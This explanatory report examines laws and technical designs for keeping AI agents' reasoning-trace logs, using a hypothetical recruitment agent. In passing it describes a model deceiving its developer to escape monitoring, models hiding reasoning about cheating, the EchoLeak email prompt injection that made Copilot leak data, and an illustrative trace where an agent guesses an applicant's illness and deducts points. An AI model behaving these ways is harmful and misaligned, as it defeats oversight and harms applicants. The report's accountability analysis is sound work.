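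The incident records are more relevant to a trace log. Under Measure 9.2, a signatory documents the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and how the signatory responded. It also writes a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safety measures that failed. A reasoning trace could be good evidence of those factors. But the signatory has to provide this information only to the best of its knowledge, so a company without a trace can still write a compliant report.

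Suppose the model behind the recruitment agent marks down applicants with career gaps at hundreds of employers. The Code's reporting rules cover breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the model company might have to report this as a serious incident. Its first report would be due within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. The root cause analysis can wait for the final report, due within 60 days after the incident ends. If the model company never stored the relevant traces because the vendor had zero data retention, it would have to work from whatever the vendor had logged.

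Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the information they gather for incident reporting for at least five years. That would cover traces a company had collected for an investigation, but not traces it had already deleted. A recital in the European Commission's chapter warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a signatory learns of it, and concludes that companies need processes for documenting relevant information in advance. This is the Code's best argument for keeping some reasoning before an incident occurs. However, the recital doesn't identify reasoning as relevant information, and a company could choose to keep inputs and outputs instead.

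### State laws on frontier developers

Several US states have laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. These laws mostly require safety documents, such as a company's plan for managing catastrophic risks, rather than run records, which show what a model did on a particular occasion.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send California summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. If a developer removes sensitive material from a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention duty applies to the safety document and not to the model's runs.

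SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. One such incident is when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might well discover such deception in a reasoning trace, but the report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. The law therefore gives developers a reason to look at traces, and perhaps to save the ones that reveal deception, but it doesn't impose a general duty to store them.

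New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had an unusually detailed clause on records, which required developers to keep information on their safety tests for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterward, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Where a test examined a model's reasoning, those records might have had to include some traces. The clause did not cover a vendor's daily screening of applicants, because it applied to the developer's tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

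Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of laws. Frontier developers should check its record-keeping clauses separately, because laws with the same aim can require companies to keep different test results and documents.

None of this changes much for the recruitment vendor. It doesn't train frontier models, and its supplier can comply with the Californian law while offering it zero data retention.

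### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The Department of Justice (2026) said the memorandum was meant to encourage safe adoption and make the department's assessments more predictable. It applies to far more companies than the state laws do and deals directly with whether they keep adequate records.

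The memorandum refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that a footnote refers to an existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The recruitment agent would fall within it, though the label could mislead a company into thinking that only the most advanced models are covered.

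The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, a guide prosecutors use when deciding on charges and settlements, has included questions about AI since September 2024. The National Law Review's *Building an AI Governance Program That Satisfies Both DOJ and SEC Compliance* lists ten of them, on topics such as risk assessment, staff training and controls against misuse. None covers whether the company could later reconstruct what a system did. The new memorandum, which supplements the guide, came from the department's work with its Super Intelligence Task Force. The task force's duties include developing guidance on how to evaluate compliance measures, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

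The fifth of the memorandum's six principles concerns records. Robinson reports that prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and what people did around it, including the instructions they gave, the choices they made and any warnings. The illustrative questions include whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. A vendor could test the first of these itself by giving the logs for one of last month's applications to an employee who has never worked on the agent and seeing whether that employee can work out what happened.

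Whether a reliable account needs reasoning traces depends on what the prosecutor is trying to establish. In Robinson's example, an agent reprices a supplier contract, emails the other party and books the order overnight. The agent's instructions, its permissions, the email and the order would show most of what it did. Its reasoning might help explain why it chose that price, but the test, as Robinson describes it, does not depend on the agent's reasons.

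The rules on criminal liability also limit how much a trace can prove. Under the first principle, using AI does not change the elements of an offence, and unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself create criminal liability. For most offences, prosecutors must show what responsible people knew or intended. Suppose the agent's reasoning included a note that the new price looked like part of an illegal arrangement with a competitor. If a manager read a summary containing that note and approved the order anyway, the summary would be important evidence, but a note nobody saw would reveal little about anyone's state of mind. A record of which reasoning staff saw could therefore be more useful here than a complete archive that nobody opened.

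Under the memorandum, prosecutors should examine whether choices such as zero data retention were reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. The memorandum does not ban zero data retention. A company that uses AI to tidy up meeting invitations could easily justify it, but one that lets an agent make payments would need a better explanation, and probably its own log of every instruction and payment.

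Some lawyers want the opposite default. Legal Tech News' *Nothing to Preserve, Nothing to Waive* (2026) argues that law firms should insist on zero data retention for any AI system that handles client work, to protect competitive intelligence and the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because zero data retention concerns the model company's copy. A law firm can still store prompts, outputs and tool calls on its own servers.

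A vendor with a zero data retention arrangement may hold only an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning. If it handles risky decisions under that arrangement, it would be sensible to record why it chose zero data retention, which other records it keeps, and whether the supplier would decrypt the reasoning for an investigation.

The memorandum creates no legal duty to do any of this. Its cover page, quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), disclaims any new legal obligation and any required "recordkeeping procedure". But a company under investigation still has a substantial incentive. Prosecutors may give it credit for a sensible, risk-based programme even if the programme failed to prevent the misconduct, and detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in its favour. A company with poor records would find it harder to show that it had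 detected anything. Prosecutors may also judge its controls inadequate, although that judgement doesn't establish an offence under most statutes. The memorandum notes limited exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering.

The recruitment vendor has a weaker incentive than a company whose agent moves money, because unfairly rejecting an applicant is usually a civil matter and the memorandum is mainly about criminal cases. A footnote does mention civil actions under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. Robinson leaves open how prosecutors will treat retention choices made to comply with privacy law, so a European vendor that deletes reasoning traces on those grounds should keep a record of its decision. The department may revise the guidance as the technology changes.

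### Chinese and Singaporean rules

China's Cybersecurity Law long predates reasoning models. It requires network operators, including companies that provide services over a network, to monitor and record network operations and security events, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so the operator of a Chinese counterpart to the recruitment agent could have to keep operational logs even if the agent only reformatted CVs.

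Two sets of Chinese rules on generated content add narrower duties. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, if a company offering such a service to the public discovers that a user is using it for illegal activity, the company must act, keep the relevant records and report the matter. Under the labelling measures that took effect in September 2025, a provider may supply content without a visible AI label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility, but the provider must then keep the related logs for at least six months.

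None of these rules singles out reasoning traces. A network log can show when a request arrived and which account sent it without recording the model's working text. The duty to keep "relevant records" of illegal use is broader, since a trace might show that the model recognised a request as part of a fraud. A provider that deleted such a trace after discovering the fraud would be taking a risk, but the rule doesn't clearly require providers to record reasoning.

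Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations on limiting what agents can do, keeping people accountable and monitoring agents once they are in use. The framework deals with how agents plan as well as how they act, so reasoning traces fit its subject better than they fit a law on network security. Because it is voluntary, its main effect is likely to be indirect, for example if a customer makes following it a condition of a contract.

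### Financial records

Financial firms must keep extensive records for their regulators, even when an AI system does the work. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep the business communications they send and receive, including internal ones, for at least three years. If an AI agent emails a client about a trade, the firm has to keep the email as it would keep an employee's.

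The agent's reasoning is harder to classify. A trace that no person receives doesn't look much like a communication. The reasoning looks more like one if the software sends a summary of it to a supervisor, who uses the summary to approve the trade. A firm could therefore bring reasoning within its record-keeping duties by circulating it, even if the original trace was outside them.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has a broader requirement. Investment firms must keep records of their services, activities and transactions sufficient for supervisors to check compliance. Much like Article 12 of the AI Act, this test depends on what the records can show. A firm might need to keep an agent's reasoning if it had no other evidence of why the agent recommended a product to a particular client. If it had a structured record of the client's circumstances and the product's suitability,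 it would have a good argument for leaving the reasoning out.

The AI Act coordinates its own log duties with these rules. If a bank uses the recruitment agent, Article 26(6) requires it to keep the logs as part of the documentation it maintains under financial services law. This affects where the bank keeps the logs and how it manages them, but does not require it to add reasoning to logs that lack it.

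### Federal employees' prompts

AI had more than 3.4 million users in the US government in May, according to an official quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. This has led to debate about whether an employee's exchange with an AI system is a federal record, which the agency may destroy only under an approved schedule.

The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, said in a memorandum that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memorandum to 21 August. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* starts from the two-part statutory definition of a record. An agency must have made or received the information in connection with public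 business, and the information must be preserved or appropriate for preservation because of its value as evidence or information. To apply this definition, agencies consider circumstances such as whether they relied on the material in a decision, circulated it or integrated it into their systems.

An employee who asks a chatbot a few preliminary questions for a paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers, has probably created no record. If the agency captures a log of an employee's AI use to investigate misconduct, that log becomes a record. The guidance also suggests that an agency may require staff to save the prompts they used to search for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act, because it may have to describe the search later.

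The guidance covers inputs, outputs and audit trails but does not mention reasoning traces. It explains that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that an AI system creates and an outside platform passively keeps, unless the agency downloads it or otherwise captures it for official use. This suggests that a hidden trace on OpenAI's servers would normally not be part of the agency's records, but a readable trace saved in a case file and used to decide the case probably would be.

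Even if a trace counts as a record, the agency might not have to keep it for long. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. A trace that a model generated while drafting a report arguably fits that description. The argument for destroying it early would be much weaker if the agency had also relied on the trace itself to justify a decision.

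Critics worry about what this approach leaves out. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published in the law and policy journal *Just Security*, that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. The danger is most serious when an AI answer influences a decision but the employee never saves the answer. The guidance counts reliance on material in decision-making as a reason to treat it as a record, and an agency that has not adopted a policy must still keep required records. But an outsider would have trouble proving that an official relied on a conversation that no longer exists.

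The US Army has a more demanding policy for its own systems. According to ExecutiveGov, an Army memorandum requires system owners to capture and manage records generated through AI tools, and to ensure that user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, are properly identified. An agency that follows this approach has less need to guess which conversations will matter, but it has to manage far more material.

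If a federal agency used the recruitment agent, the scores would very probably be records, because staff would rely on them and the agency would store them in its own systems. The ten reasoning traces behind each score would probably become records only if the agency captured them and used them officially. An agency might still have to preserve the traces for another reason, such as a court order, because the guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, as Fischer notes in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*.

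### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does the wording reach reasoning traces? | Duty or incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | No; it covers documents about the model | Duty to keep the documents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code's safety chapter | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Code binds only signatories | The Code covers monitoring and evaluators' access, but doesn't require general storage | Duty to document serious incidents; voluntary commitments on chains of thought |
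| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Not expressly; a trace may reveal a reportable incident | Duty to keep unredacted safety information and report incidents |
| Justice Department memorandum | Directed at prosecutors; affects companies they investigate | Possibly, if a reliable account depends on them | Incentive |
| Chinese log rules | Network operators and AI service providers | Not expressly; "relevant records" of illegal use might include them | Duty to keep logs and certain records |
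| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Nobody; it advises organisations that use agents | They fit its subject | Incentive |
| Financial record-keeping rules | Broker-dealers and investment firms | Sometimes, depending on how the firm uses them | Duty to keep business records |
| US Federal Records Act | Federal agencies | Probably, if an agency captures and uses them officially | Duty to keep whatever qualifies as a record |

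## Specifying what a trace log must contain

None of these rules lists the fields that a trace log needs, and the draft logging standards leave most of the choice to the provider. A vendor can decide what to log by starting from the questions someone would ask after a failure. If the rejected applicant with the score of 62 complained, for example, an investigator would want to know what happened, in what order, based on what information and why, and which step caused the outcome.

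| Question | Fields that help to answer it | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Every model call, tool call, output and error, with an identifier for the application | Ten model calls, a database query, a score of 62 and a rejection |
| In what order? | Step numbers, timestamps, and a link to the earlier step whose output each step used | The database query ran before the scoring call, which used its result |
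| On what information? | The full input to each step, and what each tool returned at the time | The CV, the job description and the applicant's database entry as it stood that morning |
| Why? | The reasoning trace, and the versions of the model and its instructions | A note that a two-year gap counts against the applicant |
| Which step caused the outcome? | The randomness, settings and software needed to run the agent again | A second run in which the database query returns something else |

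An investigator can answer most of these questions from good ordinary logs. Identifying the step that caused the outcome is harder, because the investigator may have to rerun the agent with one thing changed, and ordinary logs usually lack the details needed to do that.

A vendor that adopts an existing format should check which fields are optional. The session log format that Kainan and Hershman propose for programming agents requires the name and version of the harness and an ordered timeline of events with identifiers and times. It also has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that ran, which would reveal a switch to a fallback model. But both fields are optional, so a log could follow the format without identifying the model that scored the applicant.

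### Causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell and colleagues connect records to causes more systematically. They adapt methods that aviation investigators use to analyse human error, and divide the causes of agent incidents into three categories:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback it received in training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that passes information between the model and its tools.
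- Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes its inputs, understands them, decides what to do or carries out the decision. The paper uses "cognitive" as a label for sorting failures and does not assume that agents think as people do.

One low score can have causes in every category. The vendor might have instructed the agent to prefer continuous employment. The applicant database might have reached its request limit, so the agent never retrieved her previous application. The agent might also have mistaken parental leave for unemployment. The vendor can correct the instructions, but the employer may have to fix the database.

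The paper then matches each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. Users' prompts and outside information mainly help identify contextual factors, and scaffolding logs help identify system factors. Among the activity logs, only reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps help identify factors in every category. Investigators also need information about the system's tools and documentation of the system, including a change log for each new version.

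Vendors can easily overlook the tool information. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, any errors and their causes, and how the agent got access to it. If the database query fails and the agent carries on without the result, the final score may look normal, and an investigator could learn of the missing data only from the error record.

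The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. Public information shows that Copilot's filters failed to stop the attack, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The paper lists reasoning traces among the records that investigators would need to determine which happened. It was written without access to the traces, so the case shows a gap in the public record but not that the traces would have filled it.

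### One record for each decision

A vendor could organise these fields by writing a single record for every decision. In most companies, the software that runs the model, the software that applies business rules and the monitoring tools each keep their own logs, which are hard to combine. To solve this, *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) defines a "decision event" with six groups of fields.

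| Group | What it records | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | The information that went in | The CV and the job description |
| Decision logic | The model or rule that processed it | The model version and the scoring instructions |
| Decision boundary | The other systems that took part | The applicant database |
| Quality indicators | How confident the system was | A confidence value for the score |
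| Human override | Whether a person intervened | A recruiter's decision to interview her anyway |
| Temporal metadata | When it happened, with data for detecting later changes | A timestamp and a hash |

The schema would serve the vendor well as an index to its logs, but it contains little about reasoning. Solozobov explains that for systems that rely on machine learning alone, it records who or what authorised the output, not how the model arrived at it. The Canonical Action Representation, one of the formats the paper reviews, deliberately excludes an agent's reasoning to keep its records deterministic. Those records can establish that an action was authorised when it ran, but not that the agent meant to do the right thing.

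Agents also fit the schema badly. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov rated how many of the six groups different systems would fill without extra logging software. A rule-based system filled five, a mixture of rules and machine learning filled three, a machine-learning model with human review filled one, and a system of several cooperating agents filled none. These ratings are Solozobov's judgements, not measurements. The rating for agents concerns systems in which a lead agent delegates to others, so the recruitment agent, which makes the same ten calls each time, would probably do better. Agents fit badly because their decisions have no single moment for the software to record, so the vendor needs a record of each step as well as one of each decision.

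### Mahale's twelve requirements

Mahale's specification for such a step-by-step record lists what a provider would have to keep for someone to establish afterwards which part of an agent caused a decision. Mahale does not claim that the AI Act requires any of it. The specification has twelve requirements, R1 to R12, in four levels, and each level includes those below it.

| Level | What someone can do with the record | What it must contain |
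|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitor the system as a whole | The Act's technical documentation and whatever logs the provider chooses |
| L1 | Reconstruct the steps behind a decision | R1: the order of the steps; R2: the type of each step; R3: inputs and outputs; R4: the rule that produces the final decision |
| L2 | Run the decision again with one step changed | R5: the source of randomness; R6: token probabilities; R7: the model, software and hardware; R8: which tools are safe to repeat; R9: the outside data that tools read |
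| L3 | Defend the conclusion against a challenge | R10: a retention period as long as the documentation's; R11: coverage of every company involved; R12: full reporting of the calculated effects |

Mahale believes most monitoring software already reaches L1. The least familiar requirement at this level is R4, that the final rule must not involve a model. If a model wrote the recommendation, its variability would affect every later calculation. The recruitment vendor could comply by letting the model produce the score and having ordinary code recommend an interview for any score of 70 or more. The log would then include the version of that code.

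L2 is harder to reach because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. R5 requires the log to contain the key that generated each random draw. The key may depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If it also depended on how many draws came before, a small change early in the run would alter every later draw.

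A model can produce different texts from the same prompt even when it always chooses the most likely token. Mahale cites an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged because the server's calculations varied with its load. R7 therefore requires a detailed description of the software and hardware, including whether the server prevents this variation.

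R8 and R9 concern systems outside the model. Repeating a database query is harmless, but repeating the step that emails a rejection would send the applicant a second one. The vendor has to classify its tools in advance so that a re-run skips those that are unsafe to repeat and records that it did. The vendor also has to save what each query returned. If the employer has since corrected the applicant's database entry, a re-run that queried the database again would test a different situation from the original.

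At L3, R11 requires either one company that answers for the whole record or a shared identifier that lets several companies join their parts. An analyst may also want to know what share of a step's influence passed through later steps, but that share is meaningless when the direct and indirect influences oppose each other. In one of Mahale's examples, a step lowers the outcome by 0.10 directly and raises it by 0.40 through a later step, for a total of +0.30, so the share passing through the later step would be 133%. R12 therefore requires the analyst to record the separate effects with their plus or minus signs and to report how often no meaningful share existed.

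Mahale estimates that R1, R2, R4, R7, R8 and R12 need few resources, since they mostly change what the software records and add hardly any volume to the log. R5 needs no extra resources if developers include it from the start, but they cannot add it to old runs, so Mahale considers it the most important to adopt early. R6 needs the most resources.

Nobody has tried the specification on a live system. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether the records that monitoring tools keep would identify the steps that mattered, but published only the plan because no live regulated system was available. The cost estimates also come from reasoning, not measurement. The specification isn't centred on reasoning text, since R3 covers a reasoning trace only as part of a model call's output, and an analyst could measure a step's effect without reading the trace. A vendor that uses a hosted model would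 depend on the model company for much of R5, R6 and R7.

### Why recorded randomness matters

Mahale demonstrates the importance of R5 with an artificial chain of four steps, numbered 0 to 3. Each step produces either 0 or 1. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are fair coin tosses. Step 1 represents a retrieval, such as looking up an applicant's earlier application, and step 3 represents a tool call that acts on what the retrieval found. Step 3 copies step 1 with a probability of 90% and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome, y, is the average of the two:

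y = 0.5 × (step 1) + 0.5 × (step 3)

Steps 0 and 2 therefore have no influence on the outcome. In the run under investigation, the steps produce 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y is 1. To measure a step's effect, the analyst redraws that step many times, runs the rest of the chain each time, and subtracts the original outcome from the average of the new outcomes.

Suppose first that all the later steps also use fresh randomness. If the analyst redraws the retrieval, it equals 1 in half of the redraws, and so does the tool call. The average outcome falls to 0.5, and the effect is −0.50. If the analyst instead redraws step 0, which does nothing, the retrieval is redrawn too because it comes later in the chain. The average outcome again falls to 0.5, so step 0 also scores −0.50. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal in every run of this chain, so repeating the test more often would not distinguish the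 two steps.

If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, the effect of step 0 changes to exactly 0. When the analyst redraws step 0, the retrieval gets the same toss as before and again comes out as 1, so the outcome y stays at 1. The effect of the retrieval is still −0.50, because when the analyst redraws it, it comes out as 0 half the time, the tool call copies that 0, and y falls from 1 to 0.

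| Step | Actual role | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call that acts on the retrieval | −0.05 | −0.05 |

An investigator can use the better method only if the log contains the original randomness. Without it, the investigator could blame the wrong part of the agent even with a complete list of steps, inputs and outputs.

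But a step can influence the result and still score zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval produces 1 and the tool call produces 0, so y is 0.5. If the analyst changes the retrieval to 0 and keeps the original randomness, the tool call switches to 1. The two changes cancel out, leaving y at 0.5, so the retrieval scores zero even though it was the decisive step. If the analyst instead holds the tool call at 0 while redrawing the retrieval, the effect is −0.25, which shows that the retrieval mattered.

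This exact cancellation depends on the two steps having equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings and never saw it, so it may be rare in practice, but nobody knows how often real agents come close. A more ordinary problem is that if a step always gives the same answer to the same input, redrawing it changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero however important it was. The analyst would have to force a different answer to learn whether the step mattered.

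Investigators also need to state what they mean by "cause". Mahale compared this method with an earlier one by Jaineet Shah, which selects the last step that clearly affects the outcome. Shah's method selected the tool call in all 60 simulated runs, while Mahale's method found that the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. Shah's method finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable, and Mahale's finds the step whose own action made the difference. In the rejected applicant's case, an investigator could blame the scoring call under Shah's method but the database entry it relied on under Mahale's.

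Reusing the random numbers works less well with a real language model, because changing one step also changes the probabilities in later steps. R6 addresses this by storing the original probabilities, so that the re-run can stay as close as possible to the first run. Mahale tested this on artificial probabilities, with a change that moved 18% of the probability to different tokens. With the stored probabilities, the re-run chose the same token 82% of the time. Without them, it did so 63% of the time at best, and 0.4% at worst, when there were 100,000 possible tokens. A real model might give quite different figures.

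### What reasoning text adds

An action record shows that the agent read the CV and returned a score of 62. Several failures could have produced that score. The agent might have overlooked the line about parental leave, read the line but treated the leave as unemployment, or understood it correctly and given the gap too much weight. Ezell and colleagues call such failures errors of observation, understanding and decision-making. The vendor would address the first by fixing the software that extracts text from CVs, the second by clarifying the instructions, and the third by changing the scoring criteria. A reasoning trace will often indicate which fix is needed.

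Reasoning can also contain false assumptions and plans that the agent never carried out. If the agent considered searching for an applicant's social media profile and then decided against it, the action record would not show this, though the vendor would probably still want to know.

However, the text of a reasoning trace may not faithfully reflect the model's actual reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide such behaviour.

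An investigator can sometimes check the reasons given in a trace by experiment. If the trace gives the career gap as a reason for lowering the score, the vendor can use the rest of the log to run the agent again with the gap removed from the CV. If the score stays the same over many runs, the gap probably mattered less than the trace suggests.

Reasoning traces cannot replace a record of what tools returned. The agent may write that the applicant has never applied before even though the database query failed. Reasoning traces also cannot replace a record of which model and instructions were in use, since the model may lack information about its own version or describe its instructions inaccurately.

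Some factual questions also require labels and links that neither a list of actions nor a trace normally provides. Janssen gives the example of two agents at the same firm. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned deal, and the other is allowed to message the firm's traders, but confidential information must not pass from the first agent to the second. A list of actions shows that one agent read and the other wrote. To establish whether confidential information passed between them, the record must label the documents as confidential and the message as going to the traders, and must show whether the message drew on the documents.

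The same would apply if the applicant alleged that the agent had used information about her health. The log would need to label the relevant database field as health data and link the query to the scoring call that received the result. Even then, the log could prove only that the information reached that call, because, as Janssen acknowledges, such a record cannot capture what happens inside the model.

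### Full text, summaries, hashes and triggers

The vendor can store the reasoning in full, as a summary, as a hash, or only when a trigger occurs. The figures below assume that a summary is a tenth as long as the original and that a trigger occurs in 5% of applications.

| What the vendor keeps | What an investigator can do with it | Main weakness | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read and search all the reasoning | It holds the most personal data | 80 MB |
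| Summary | Get a general idea of the reasoning | It may omit the passage that matters, and nobody can check it without the original | 8 MB |
| Hash only | Confirm that a copy from elsewhere is unaltered | It is useless if no copy survives | 0.32 MB |
| Full text after a trigger, hashes for the rest | Read the reasoning in the selected cases | The trigger may miss a case or come too late | About 4.3 MB |

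The full text adds up to roughly 29 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Inputs could take more space than the reasoning if the software saved the whole prompt for each of the ten calls, but the vendor can avoid this by storing each CV once and having the ten entries refer to it.

The token probabilities in R6 take up far more space than the text. If the vendor keeps the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with 4 bytes for each token's identity and 4 for its probability, each of the agent's 20 million daily reasoning tokens needs 160 bytes. That adds 3.2 gigabytes a day, 40 times the volume of the text, or about 1.2 terabytes a year. Saving the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens in a large vocabulary, at 4 bytes each, would take 8 terabytes a day. The 20-token list only approximates the full distribution, but R6 allows a provider to keep summary statistics.

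A vendor could afford to store 3.2 gigabytes a day, but few would have a good reason to keep that data for every applicant. Mahale accepts that the estimates are still possible without R6, though less precise. It would be reasonable to implement R5 from the start wherever the vendor controls the model, and to save probabilities only in tests or for especially sensitive uses.

Solozobov proposes a similar compromise for whole decision records. Every decision gets a lightweight record, those that exceed a threshold get more context, and high-stakes decisions get the full set of fields. This suits fraud-detection systems, which make decisions at very high rates. The recruitment agent handles only 1,000 applications a day, and its vendor would struggle to argue that rejecting someone for a job is low-stakes. Data-protection law gives the vendor a better reason to discard reasoning text, because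 it restricts how much personal information the vendor may keep.

### Protecting the log

An investigator has to know whether anyone changed the vendor's records after they were made. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks protection against tampering on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can alter entries without detection. Level 1 prevents people from deleting or reordering entries, level 2 links the entries by hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the approaches the paper surveyed had any cryptographic protection or way of revealing tampering.

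*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple hash chain. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the applicant's score from 62 to 71 after she complains, the hash stored with that entry no longer matches its contents. If the person also replaces that hash, the new one doesn't match the one used to calculate the next entry's hash. A checking program can scan the log and report the first mismatch.

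*AuditWeave* (2026) explains that anyone who controls the storage could still alter an entry and then recalculate the entire chain. The vendor can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to someone else, such as an independent timestamping service. If the vendor did so every evening, it could no longer rewrite the previous day's entries without detection. It would send only 32 bytes a day and would not have to disclose any applicant's data.

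An outside party matters most when the company that runs the log has something to lose. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about CloudTrail, an AWS service that protects the integrity of cloud logs. Customers have to trust AWS to run it, and that trust breaks down if AWS is a party to a dispute. The recruitment vendor would be in the same position if the applicant sued, since it would be relying on a log it had written and stored itself.

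A digital signature identifies who produced a record. Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping the log store and signing key out of reach of the agent's tools so that the agent cannot alter its own log. They describe this as a design and do not report on its use in practice. They add that a valid signature does not show that a record is true or complete. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly states that a hash can prove that a record existed and has not changed, but not who wrote it, whether they had permission, or whether it is correct. A company could therefore hash and sign a fabricated reasoning trace.

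Hashes and signatures also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that detecting such an event requires a second record from a different source. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To check this, an auditor compares the agent's log with the logs of the server that grants permissions and the gateway through which all email must pass.

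For one email, the permission server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and attachment, so the firm's claim holds for that email. For a second, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, which suggests that someone agreed, but the permission server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the server's log no longer exists, so the auditor cannot reach a conclusion.

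The recruitment vendor could make similar comparisons. If the employer's applicant system received 1,000 applications on Monday and the trace log covers 990, ten are missing, even if all the hashes match. The vendor could also check the employer's email gateway for rejections that the agent sent but that are missing from the log.

Reasoning traces seldom have a second record, because only the software that runs the model handles the text. But a vendor that uses a model hosted by OpenAI can check the calls and token counts in its log against its bill. A shortfall in the log would reveal missing calls, although a matching total would not prove that the stored summaries are accurate. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no such bill, so it would need someone else to keep an independent count.

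## Meeting data-protection law when storing traces

A complete trace log contains detailed information about every job applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it applies to the log whether or not the AI Act requires one.

Ordinary logs raise the same issue. datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog, points out that many AI logs contain personal data such as operators' names and users' inputs. But a vendor usually knows in advance which fields of an ordinary log hold such data. A reasoning trace is free text, so personal data can appear anywhere in it. Suppose an applicant named Maria Keller mentions in her CV that she volunteers for a multiple sclerosis (MS) charity, and one of the agent's traces contains this passage:

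> Maria Keller has a two-year gap and volunteers for an MS charity. She has MS, so her attendance will be unreliable. Deduct 10 points.

The first sentence repeats her CV, but the second states guesses about her health and reliability as facts, although she may just have a friend with MS. Neither guess appears in the CV or the score, so the trace log may be the only place where the employer holds a diagnosis for her.

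A company might argue that the passage is the model's analysis, not data about Keller. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *YS and Others* (2014), holding that the legal analysis in a file on a residence application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. But in *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. The passage about Keller is much closer to an examiner's comments, since it evaluates her and lowers her score.

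### Experiments on private data in traces

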